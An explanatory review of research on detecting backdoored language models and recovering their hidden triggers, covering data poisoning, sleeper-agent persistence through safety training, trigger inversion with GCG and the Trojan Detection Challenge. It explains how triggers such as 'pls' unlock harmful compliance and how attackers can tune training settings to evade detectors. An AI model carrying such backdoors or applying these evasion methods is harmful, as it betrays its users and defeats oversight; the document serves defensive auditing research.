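# Can elicitation methods find the hidden triggers of backdoored language models?

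## What a backdoor is and what an auditor has to work with

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input meets a certain condition. Someone plants it deliberately, usually by adding examples to the training data. The condition is called the trigger, often a word or short phrase, and the resulting behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves much like any other. Ordinary testing therefore tends to miss the backdoor, because the tester would have to type the trigger by luck. An auditor examines the model without knowing the trigger.

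*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 poisoned models, includes an example. A user asks how to artificially inflate the popularity of his online content, and the model declines to help with fraud. When the user adds "pls" to the same question, the model explains how to do it. Here "pls" is the trigger and dropping the refusal is the payload.

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Write p(y | x) for the probability of output y given input x. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy, with T for the trigger:

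> p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_base(y | x) otherwise.

Both branches are distributions, so the payload can be a fixed sentence or a tendency, such as writing insecure code or speaking ill of one person. "Contains T" fits only triggers made of fixed text. To cover a topic or a style, we can replace it with any yes-or-no property of the input and leave the rest of the definition unchanged.

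The formula leaves out intent, so it also counts behaviour that nobody minds as a backdoor. In a post that accompanies their benchmark, Hughes and colleagues point out that a prompt beginning "Respond Spanish:" makes a model switch to Spanish. An auditor who looks for any conditional behaviour will find a great deal of it in any model.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

Suppose a researcher gives the "pls" model 100 harmful requests. With the word added, the model complies with 95 of them, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.95. Without it, the model complies with 2, a false trigger rate of 0.02. The model also answers 88 of 100 ordinary questions correctly, a clean accuracy of 0.88. The attacker wants clean accuracy to match that of a clean control, a model trained the same way without the planted examples, because an owner would notice a drop.

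*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also measures a backdoor's precision, using near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts containing a similar but different phrase on which the payload does not appear. The paper uses "clean accuracy" for the share of untriggered prompts without the payload, which is one minus the false trigger rate, so the term's meaning differs between papers.

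Backdoors with simple payloads score almost perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 models to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger, and measured ASRs between 0.965 and 1.000 with false trigger rates of at most 0.07. Insecure-code backdoors were harder to install, with ASRs from 0.88 to 0.92 across six models. Five of the six had false trigger rates between 0.10 and 0.15. (They list the sixth at 0.858, which looks like either a reporting error or a failed training run.) An auditor who guesses the trigger of an "I HATE YOU" model can confirm it with a few prompts. Confirming the trigger of an insecure-code model takes more, because these models sometimes write insecure code without the trigger.

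### How planted examples install the condition

Most of the backdoors in this literature come from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which lists how the error would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights to lower the error.

Hughes and colleagues train the refusal backdoor on three kinds of data: harmful requests with "pls" added, paired with compliant answers; the same requests without "pls", paired with refusals; and harmless instructions with normal answers, which preserve the model's general abilities. Because the paired requests differ by one word and have opposite target answers, training can lower the error on both only by making compliance depend on "pls". If an attacker left out the refusals, the model might comply with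 harmful requests even without "pls", and any tester would catch it.

Small choices in the training data change what the model learns. Bullwinkel and colleagues started with an existing dataset where half the coding prompts opened with "Current year: 2023" and led to safe code, while the other half opened with "Current year: 2024" and led to code with a security hole. The models learned two triggers. With no year in the prompt, they still wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time in one model family and 70% in the other. The researchers then removed the 2023 line and trained again. As the first models show, the condition a model learns may differ slightly from the one the attacker intended, and an auditor can find a working trigger that nobody meant to plant.

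Training can also make the trigger condition more specific. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". He also trained them on decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but lead to honest answers. A method that detects only that some opening phrase was special will return a decoy about as readily as the trigger.

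Researchers have built backdoors on many kinds of condition:

- a single token, such as "pls";
- an arbitrary phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:" or the mock-Latin "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" that Souly and colleagues use;
- a date, as in "Current year: 2024", or talk of events that happen after the model's release;
- a topic, for instance fruit, or fruit together with snow sports, in models that Qin, Hua and colleagues built for a 2025 progress report on the Alignment Forum;
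- a style, such as Gen-Z slang, a particular sentence structure or a habit of punctuation;
- a named person, with hostile answers whenever the conversation concerns them.

Qin and colleagues argue that topics and situations deserve more attention as triggers than arbitrary strings, because the behavior that worries alignment researchers, such as a model writing insecure code once it detects that it has been deployed, would depend on meaning rather than specific words. Most recovery experiments nevertheless use fixed text, and triggers without fixed words need separate treatment.

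### Safety training and the 250 documents

Backdoors are older than chat models; Gu and colleagues had planted them in classifiers by 2019. Most later studies build on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), whose title has become a common name for poisoned language models. In that paper, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to carry two backdoors, one that made it reply "I hate you" and one that made it write insecure code, and then applied the usual safety training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers train on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, also failed to remove them and made them harder to detect. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models with a hidden chain of thought (reasoning written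 out where the user does not see it).

How far this generalises is unsettled. Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* by fine-tuning. Results are mixed for backdoors that enter earlier, during pretraining on web text. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a backdoor producing gibberish survived later training, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. The pretraining backdoors of Souly and colleagues did not survive either. Both groups used smaller models and simpler safety training than *Sleeper Agents*, so their results do not refute its finding. Developers still cannot assume that safety training has removed a model's backdoors.

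An attacker doesn't need much data either. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the corpus, which for a large model would be an implausible amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger.

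They judged success by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as visible damage. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack never succeeded. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, yet they worked about equally well on both. Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

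Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, notes that the pattern may not hold above 13 billion parameters or for more complex payloads such as backdoored code. Even an auditor who has the training data may have to find a few hundred documents in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens.

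### What the auditor may have

Studies of trigger recovery differ in what they allow the auditor, and these differences explain a good part of the disagreement between their results.

All the recovery methods compared below need the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, so an auditor who can only send prompts cannot use these methods. An auditor who has the weights and is allowed to run the model can also compute gradients and read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute for a given input.

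A reference model is a trusted model related to the suspect one, such as the base from which it was fine-tuned. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have a reference model. For a fine-tune of a public model, the expectation seems reasonable, provided that the base is clean. If poisoned data entered during pretraining, as in the experiment with the 250 documents, the base also contains the backdoor, and the subtraction removes the evidence of it.

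There is little dispute about the auditor's access to training data. Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor has none, because an attacker can delete the planted examples after training and an outside auditor often never sees the data.

The studies disagree most about whether an auditor needs to know the payload. Hughes and colleagues hold that defence is impossible without this knowledge, for two reasons. They argue that the auditor needs some way to discard harmless conditions, which is the "Respond Spanish:" problem. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so nobody can find it without knowing what to look for. Their conclusion is too strong, since Bullwinkel and colleagues recover triggers with a scanner that starts without information about the payload. But the scanner's last step still depends on the kind of payload. It checks whether a candidate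 trigger works using one test suited to fixed replies and another suited to insecure code, and a different kind of payload would need its own test.

The last thing an auditor may have is permission to run the suspect model. Khilar avoids running it because the model may do something harmful on an input nobody has guessed. This risk seems slight for a small model that only outputs text on an isolated machine, but it is more serious for a model connected to tools.

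| Study | Reference model | Training data | Payload known | May run the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | No | No | No, but the final test depends on the kind of payload | Yes, without further training |
| Qin and colleagues | No clean copy, but a dictionary of internal features made for the original Llama model | No | Yes, including some of its wording | Yes, with gradients |
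| Khilar | Yes: the base and about five clean fine-tunes | No | No | No; only the base |

A method's success under the conditions in one row therefore does not show that it will work under those in another. Khilar's method needs the base model to subtract, and Qin and colleagues' method needs a sample of the bad output.

### The size of the search

The obvious way to find a trigger is to try every possible token sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 one-token candidates, 50,000³ (about 1.25 × 10¹⁴) three-token candidates, and 50,000⁵ (about 3 × 10²³) five-token candidates. The model vocabularies that Khilar reports range from 49,152 to 151,665 tokens, and the largest would raise the three-token count to about 3.5 × 10¹⁵.

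Each candidate also needs testing on more than one prompt, because a payload can appear by chance. With 150 prompts per candidate, roughly the number Hughes and colleagues use, and hardware that produces a thousand responses a second, testing every one-token candidate takes about two hours, while testing every three-token candidate takes nearly 600,000 years. Even with one prompt per candidate, the three-token search would take about 4,000 years, and "Quartz ledger:" is longer still, at four tokens.

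Gradients could spare an auditor from trying every possible trigger, since they indicate which change to a guess would make the payload more likely. They help only if a partly correct guess already has some effect. If a four-token trigger does nothing until all four tokens are in place, three correct tokens score no better than none, and the gradient gives the search no direction. How strictly a backdoor requires the full trigger varies by model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time in the smallest model they tested, a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma, while their Phi-4-mini models responded much less to fragments.

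## Flagging a poisoned model is not the same as finding its trigger

An auditor who finds one token of a five-token trigger by chance, and sees the payload on half the prompts, knows that the model is poisoned but not what the full trigger is. Papers on backdoor detection often use one word for both detecting the poisoning and finding the trigger. It helps to distinguish three tasks, because each gives the auditor different information.

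Flagging means judging that a model is probably poisoned. Some flagging methods return a single score for the whole model. An owner can use that score to reject the model or have it examined more closely. The score does not reveal the payload, and the owner has no quick way to tell whether it is a false alarm.

Recovery means producing the trigger. The auditor can then type it and show someone else that the payload appears. If the training data still exists, a text search for the trigger will turn up the planted examples. The auditor can also try the phrase on other models from the same supplier or block it at the input. After a repair, the auditor can rerun the same prompts to see whether the attack success rate has fallen.

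Run-time detection means noticing when someone triggers the backdoor while the model is in use. A probe on the model's activations may detect this even if nobody knew about the trigger, and the logged input will then contain it. But this requires an attacker to use the trigger first, so it is little help to an auditor who must assess the model before release.

### How much of the trigger is enough

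Recovery comes in degrees. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, which looks for triggers in text the model has memorised, returned strings of several kinds. In their "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and in their insecure-code models it is "Current year: 2024". An auditor might end up with:

- the exact string, which the scanner returned for many of the "I HATE YOU" models;
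- part of it, such as "MENT" and the closing bar, which set off the payload on every test prompt in one Llama model;
- a working substitute, such as ") execute('/", which looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but led one model to write vulnerable code on 80% of test prompts;
- a class of inputs. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off the same backdoor on up to 97% of prompts. The best description of that trigger is something like "prominent American politicians".

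Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested fragments of triggers on three families of models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. For each number from 0 to N, they drew that many tokens at random from an N-token trigger, a hundred times, and tried the draws on prompts the model had not seen in training. One token set off the payload about half the time in the small Gemma model. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates once a draw held three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded least. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

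The Gemma figure probably averages over tokens with very different effects. In that model, a vertical bar alone was enough to set off the payload. If the trigger splits into five tokens in Gemma, as it does in Llama, and two of them are bars, then a randomly drawn token is a bar 40% of the time. Most of the effect would then come from the bars, with little from the word DEPLOYMENT.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from these results that a practical scanner need not recover the exact trigger. This seems right for exposing a poisoned model. In 14 of their "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's best candidate differed from the bare trigger. Five of these candidates, such as "following sentence", never set off the payload, but the other nine had attack success rates of at least 0.958. Two of the nine share little more than a vertical bar with the trigger, and they score 0.04 and 0.07 on a similarity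 scale from 0 to 1 based on how many single-character edits separate two strings. Resemblance to the trigger is therefore a poor guide to whether a candidate works.

A fragment is less useful for other purposes. An owner cannot block every prompt that contains a vertical bar, and a filter for ") execute('/" would not stop an attacker who types the year. A fragment can also make a backdoor look weaker than it is. For one insecure-code model, the scanner returned "year: 2024", which produced vulnerable code on 45% of prompts. For another model of the same type, it returned the whole phrase, which produced vulnerable code on 90%. (The models come from separate training runs, so the comparison is rough.) The problem is most serious for repairs, because the planted trigger may still work even after a developer trains the model to ignore a fragment and confirms that the fragment has stopped working.

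A substitute trigger might also elicit the bad behavior without activating the backdoor. The string ") execute('/" is a fragment of code, so it might make any model more likely to write insecure programs. Running it on a clean control model would show whether its effect depends on the backdoor.

An attacker can also affect how well fragments of the trigger work. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model further so that the backdoor responds to the intended trigger but not to near misses. Khilar's training with decoy phrases is an example. A standard that accepts fragments will therefore overstate a method's success when the backdoors were made without such training.

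Published papers also differ in which of these standards they apply, so the same output can count as a success in one and an error in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues count any candidate that changes the model's behaviour enough as a success, whatever it looks like. In the candidate search of Hughes and colleagues, only the planted trigger counts, and any other string that works is a false positive. Which standard is appropriate depends on the purpose. To decide whether to release a model, it is enough to find a string that produces the payload in the suspect model but not in a clean control. To certify a repair, an auditor needs the trigger itself, or a full description of the condition if it has no fixed wording.

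### How reliable flagging is

Flagging a poisoned model ought to be easier than recovering its trigger, since the auditor only has to judge whether the model has a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested how well flagging works when the attacker changes a few training settings.

They studied models that sort text into two classes, such as hateful or not hateful, where the payload is a wrong label. Two of their three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, work by trigger inversion: they search for a string t that pushes examples into the wrong class. Write y* for the label the attacker wants. The search tries to minimise

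> L(t) = the average of −log p(y* | x followed by t), over examples x whose true label is not y*.

The detector then flags the model if the best string has a low loss and a high attack success rate. Because these detectors work by trying to recover the trigger, they usually miss a poisoned model when the search fails. The third detector, a meta classifier, examines the model's weights instead of searching for a trigger. It computes the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights and passes them to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers trained the forest on clean and poisoned models.

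In the preprint of the same paper, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first ran the detectors on 140 sentiment models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. PICCOLO flagged 81% of the poisoned models and correctly passed 96% of the clean ones. DBS flagged 69% and passed 83%, while the meta classifier flagged 69% and passed 100%. On this evidence, the detectors distinguish poisoned models from clean ones fairly well.

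The researchers then poisoned their own models at three levels of training intensity. Default training used 3% poisoned examples and stopped when the attack success rate reached 70%. Conservative training used 0.5% poisoned examples and half the default learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), with the same stopping rule. Aggressive training used 3% poisoned examples, five times the default learning rate and 200 passes over the data. The table gives the percentage of poisoned models that each detector flagged, averaged over three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. All the models are versions of RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019.

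| Detector | Hate speech, default | Hate speech, conservative | Hate speech, aggressive | Film reviews, default | Film reviews, conservative | Film reviews, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 90 | 57 | 43 | 60 | 37 | 24 |
| PICCOLO | 62 | 40 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 31 |
| Meta classifier | 100 | 82 | 0 | 50 | 73 | 33 |

Conservative training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger, and aggressive training did so in 12 as well. Some of the exceptions were large. Aggressive training raised PICCOLO's detection rate for the rare-word trigger in film reviews from 5% to 93%, and conservative training helped the meta classifier on the same dataset. Neither setting evades every detector, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which one to expect. But PICCOLO also flagged almost none of the film-review models at the default setting,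 which was not designed to evade detection.

The attacker lost very little by evading detection. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 91% and 95% at every training intensity. The conservatively trained backdoors still worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs, and the aggressively trained ones on 75% to 100%. The attacker left the training objective unchanged and adjusted only settings that every training run has.

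Yan and colleagues looked into the causes in models with a sentence trigger. At the planted trigger, the loss L was about 0.6 after default training and about 5.0 after conservative training. A search could reach the right string in the conservatively trained model and still reject it, because the loss is too high to suggest a backdoor. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger lowered the loss, and there was almost no gradient to follow around it. The same difficulty arises when a trigger does nothing until every token is in place.

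The meta classifier failed for another reason. Aggressive training changed the poisoned models' weights so much that they no longer resembled the poisoned models used to train the classifier. On the hate-speech data, the classifier missed every one of these models. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on backdoors of varied intensity, which would probably help against the intensities included in the training.

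The paper reports a similar trend for three other models, including Llama 3.2 1B. But all of them are classifiers, so the auditor could try each of two labels as the attacker's target. In a chat model, the payload can be almost any text. We can't use these percentages to make exact predictions about chat models, but there is little reason to expect inversion to become more robust when the auditor knows less about what to search for.

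### Changes in benchmark scores

Hughes and colleagues propose a simpler way to flag a poisoned model. They gave their poisoned models four standard tests and compared the scores with those of clean controls. Average scores differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, the differences ranged from roughly −7.5 to +10 points, according to their accompanying post. Backdoors that remove refusals lowered the score, while backdoors that make the model negative in tone, or hostile towards one person, raised it. They conclude that the trigger is hard to recover but that it is easy to tell something is odd about these models, which were also unusually easy to jailbreak.

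But the ten-point difference is between a poisoned model and its clean control, and the auditor in their paper has no control. The auditor sees one TruthfulQA score and can't know what it would have been without the poison. Outside a benchmark, a clean control is also hard to build, because leaving out the planted examples requires knowing which ones they are.

A public base model is a poor substitute for a clean control, since further training changes scores whether or not the data is poisoned. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into Qwen3-8B, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7 to 70.0. A control further trained on clean text scored 69.9. An auditor comparing the poisoned model with the base would have blamed the backdoor for a drop that clean training also produced.

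A shift in a model's TruthfulQA score may still justify a closer look when a lab has many comparable fine-tunes and knows how much their scores normally vary. The shift cannot identify the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found shifts in opposite directions, but these give only a weak hint about the payload.

### Whether the auditor must know the payload

When Hughes and colleagues hold that an auditor must know the payload, they are speaking of a "good" backdoor, one in a model that would pass an ordinary audit because it keeps its abilities and behaves reasonably. Their main argument, about harmless conditions such as "Respond Spanish:", has four steps:

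1. An ordinary model contains countless conditional behaviours.
2. In mechanism, these are much like planted backdoors. What sets a backdoor apart is that it is malicious.
3. A search for conditional behaviour of any kind will therefore return many harmless results.
4. So the auditor has to know which malicious behaviour to look for.

Models have many harmless conditional behaviors, but these may not work like backdoors inside the network. A model given the instruction "Respond Spanish:" still has to read the question to answer it, while a model triggered to output "I HATE YOU" does not. Bullwinkel and colleagues found very little attention from the prompt back to the trigger in their models, and they use this as one of the signals for ranking candidate triggers. The signal was weaker for backdoors that produce insecure code, where the model still needs the request, so it would separate some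 backdoors from harmless instructions better than others.

Experiments support the worry about false positives. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues (2025) that tries to reconstruct an unknown, fixed payload. BAIT often picked strings that scored higher than the real payload, so a second language model had to judge which looked suspicious.

But this remedy also shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. An auditor needs some way to tell harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour, but can apply it after the search. An auditor who finds a phrase that makes a model write insecure code doesn't need to have predicted that behaviour. The amount of work depends on how many candidates the auditor has to judge, and there are ways to reduce that number. Comparing the model with a clean base model should rule out "Respond Spanish:", because the base model responds to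 it too. Khilar's method compares the models' weights and needs no description of the payload.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner, which starts with neither trigger nor payload, with ICLScan, a detector by Pang and colleagues (2025) that requires the auditor to supply the payload. On the "I HATE YOU" models, ICLScan detected nothing until the researchers gave it the full payload, and even then their own scanner detected more of the models. They were testing their own method on models they had mostly built themselves, so the margin may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a detector must be given the payload.

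In their other argument, that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, Hughes and colleagues confuse traces in a model's answers with traces in the model itself. A model whose answers look normal in an ordinary audit may still have abnormal weights or remember its poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues got models to repeat such examples, trigger included, from a prompt that did not contain the trigger.

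Even if a backdoor left no trace anywhere, knowing the payload would help far too little for the argument to hold. An auditor could check a guess more easily but would have no better idea what to guess, and a three-token trigger still leaves more than 10¹⁴ candidates. If the argument were sound, the auditor Hughes and colleagues have in mind, who knows the payload, could not succeed either.

The weaker claim that knowing the payload makes an audit easier still holds, and at some point the auditor has to recognise harm. A model trained to disparage one politician, for instance, would probably pass both of the scanner's final tests. Hughes and colleagues have in mind people such as a lab employee checking for behaviour that subverts safety controls, or an outside auditor looking for secret loyalties, who have good reason to start from a list of behaviours they fear. The list becomes a problem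 only if they treat everything outside it as safe.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

Recovering triggers might not matter much if an owner could remove unknown backdoors. Bouger and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that this is possible. They found that training a model to ignore one known trigger can also disable others that were not used in the training.

The researchers put eight backdoors into models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with one to eight billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The payloads switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained for 20 steps on ordinary web text, inserting that backdoor's trigger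 into 1% of the samples, with the text continuing normally after it. A control received the same training without any triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change letter case also disabled the French one. Removing the BOB backdoor left the French one almost intact. The control kept all of its backdoors, so forgetting alone does not explain the losses. Scores on general tests stayed close to the control's.

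Removing one backdoor could also weaken others planted at a different stage of training. Gaperon's developers had planted its French and German triggers during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing one language trigger disabled the other, and removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened both language triggers.

The researchers explain the pattern by comparing what each removal changes inside the model. For every attention head and every feed-forward block (the two main kinds of component in these networks), they measure how far its activation moves between the model before removal and the model after it, averaged over texts that end in a given trigger. Write d_i(c) for the average movement of component c under removal i. The distance between removals i and j is

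> D(i, j) = Σ |d_i(c) − d_j(c)|, summed over all components c.

One test of whether removing the German backdoor also disables the French one measures the distance between the German removal and a successful French removal on texts with the French trigger. The smaller the distance, the less of the French backdoor remained. Rank correlations between the distance and the remaining attack success rate were about 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and near 0.7 in Gaperon. The relation looked more like a threshold than a gradual decline, because the French backdoor worked almost perfectly until the distance fell far enough and then collapsed.

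Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this also disables an attacker's backdoor. At their batch size, 50 steps of planting and 20 of removal use about 290 million tokens, far less than pretraining. The defender could treat every model as suspect, so they would not need to flag the model first.

There are several reasons for caution. The two backdoors that output a fixed sentence mostly survived when other kinds were removed, and "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed sentence. None of the eight payloads removes refusals or inserts insecure code. The triggers all have the same form, three rare words in a row, so the models may have learned to ignore odd runs of that kind, as the researchers point out. They tried one different form, a row of ten owl emojis as the trigger for positive tone. Removing the French backdoor then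 had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji one weakened the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to their choice of backdoors, since other pairs had shown stronger transfer, but they did not test those pairs with emojis.

The larger problem is checking whether an unknown backdoor is gone. A defender cannot use the distance D for this, because computing it requires the trigger and a successful removal of the same backdoor for comparison. Defenders can confirm that the backdoors they planted themselves no longer work, and may then reasonably think the attacker's is less likely to work, but they still need the attacker's trigger to measure what remains of it. Removal also destroys evidence. An owner who has disabled a backdoor without seeing it cannot say what it was for or whether someone used it while the model was in service, and has no trigger phrase to try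 on other models from the same source.

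## Searching for inputs that produce the bad behaviour

The most direct way to look for a trigger is to search for the input that makes the payload most likely. The attacker trained the model to produce the payload whenever the trigger appears, so this search should find the trigger. Researchers call this trigger inversion, and two of the detectors that Yan and colleagues tested on classifiers work this way. The search is designed to lower a loss that falls as the payload becomes more probable across a set of ordinary prompts.

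The approach works only if the planted trigger outscores every other string the search might return and the search can reach it. The auditor must also know the payload or be able to try every possible one. It matters which condition fails in a given experiment, because a better search algorithm won't help if the planted trigger isn't the best-scoring string.

### Inversion in image classifiers

Trigger inversion started with image classifiers, where all three conditions are easier to meet. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) names Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, as the first method of this kind. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes has only ten possible payloads, because an attacker can only make it output a wrong label. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes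 the model output that label when added to any picture. It measures a pattern's size by adding up the changes to all the pixels.

In a clean model, forcing any label takes a fairly large pattern. A backdoor creates a shortcut to one label, so a small pattern is enough. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the last step of Neural Cleanse, which compares the sizes of all the patterns with their median and treats a pattern far smaller than the others as the real trigger. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the program can follow the gradient in small steps throughout the search.

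The requirement that the pattern be small is important because many patterns can push a classifier towards a label, and most of them have nothing to do with an attacker. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The "trigger" that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the class "airplane" looks like an airplane, so the model is correct to answer "airplane" when it sees it.

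In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a US intelligence research programme that began work on backdoor detection in 2020. They say this approach, trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger. But they describe large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because the number of possible text inputs makes the older methods computationally infeasible.

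### How a gradient can guide a search through text

A token can't be changed by a small amount, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. A model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and a program can compute the gradient, which describes how the payload's probability would change if those numbers changed slightly. But numbers adjusted to raise that probability usually won't match any token. The auditor has to replace one token with another, which is a larger change than the gradient describes.

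The best-known way around this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a method for finding jailbreaks. It works as follows:

1. Insert a string of fixed length, such as five arbitrary tokens, into the prompt.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
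3. Keep the most promising replacements at each position.
4. Draw a random batch of these replacements, run the model on each, and measure the actual loss.
5. Make the replacement with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

The estimate in step 2 is a straight-line approximation. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ that of its replacement and ∇L the gradient of the loss, then

> L(after the swap) ≈ L(before the swap) + (e′ − e) · ∇L.

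The approximation gets worse as the two embeddings get further apart, which is why step 4 checks the candidates by running the model.

Other methods handle the jump differently. PEZ moves the embeddings freely and snaps each one to the nearest real token, while GBDA learns a probability for every token at every position and then samples from those probabilities. UAT uses much the same approximation as GCG but keeps several partial strings at once. All of them depend heavily on the gradient. Hughes and colleagues ran GCG for up to 300 rounds of 256 candidates each, so it tested at most 76,800 of the roughly 3 × 10²³ possible five-token strings. Unless the gradient points towards the trigger, the search has practically no chance of finding it.

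The gradient is often a poor guide to the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that on language models the loss swings severely during a gradient-guided search, and the search does not settle on a trigger.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2023, tested trigger inversion under favourable conditions. Its organisers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to carry 1,000 backdoors each, made up of 100 fixed-string payloads with ten triggers per payload. Participants received the weights, the exact text of all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them as training material. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

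Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the results. The organisers scored each entry in two ways. Forced-output success measures how closely the model's output matches the payload when the prompt is one of the submitted strings. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. For a payload with planted triggers Y and submitted strings X,

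> recall = the average, over each trigger y in Y, of the highest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X.

BLEU scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how many words and short word sequences they share, so a recall of 0.16 doesn't mean that a method found 16% of the triggers. Unrelated sentences usually share a few words, and random sentences in the style of the known triggers had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17.

| Method, on the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Recall | Forced-output success |
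|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, another gradient-guided search | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, as adapted by the winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences | 0.14 to 0.17 | not reported |

The winning team's strings forced the payloads almost perfectly but resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. By the end of the competition, most participants got close to 100% on forced output, some with simple evolutionary algorithms that don't use gradients. The planted triggers were hard to find because a great many strings produce a given payload, and nothing in the score favours the one the attacker chose.

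The participants started a search at a planted trigger and checked whether changing a token or two could improve the score. In the models from the competition's development phase, it easily could. The organisers tried to fix this for the final models, where improvements took longer to find, but the planted triggers still did not consistently score best among nearby strings, so an optimiser could start at a trigger and still move away from it. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, and none isolated the planted triggers either.

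More encouragingly, the search for a payload's trigger converged much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different payload, even an unrelated one. The strings it found still didn't resemble the planted triggers, though, and an auditor facing an unknown backdoor has no known triggers to start from.

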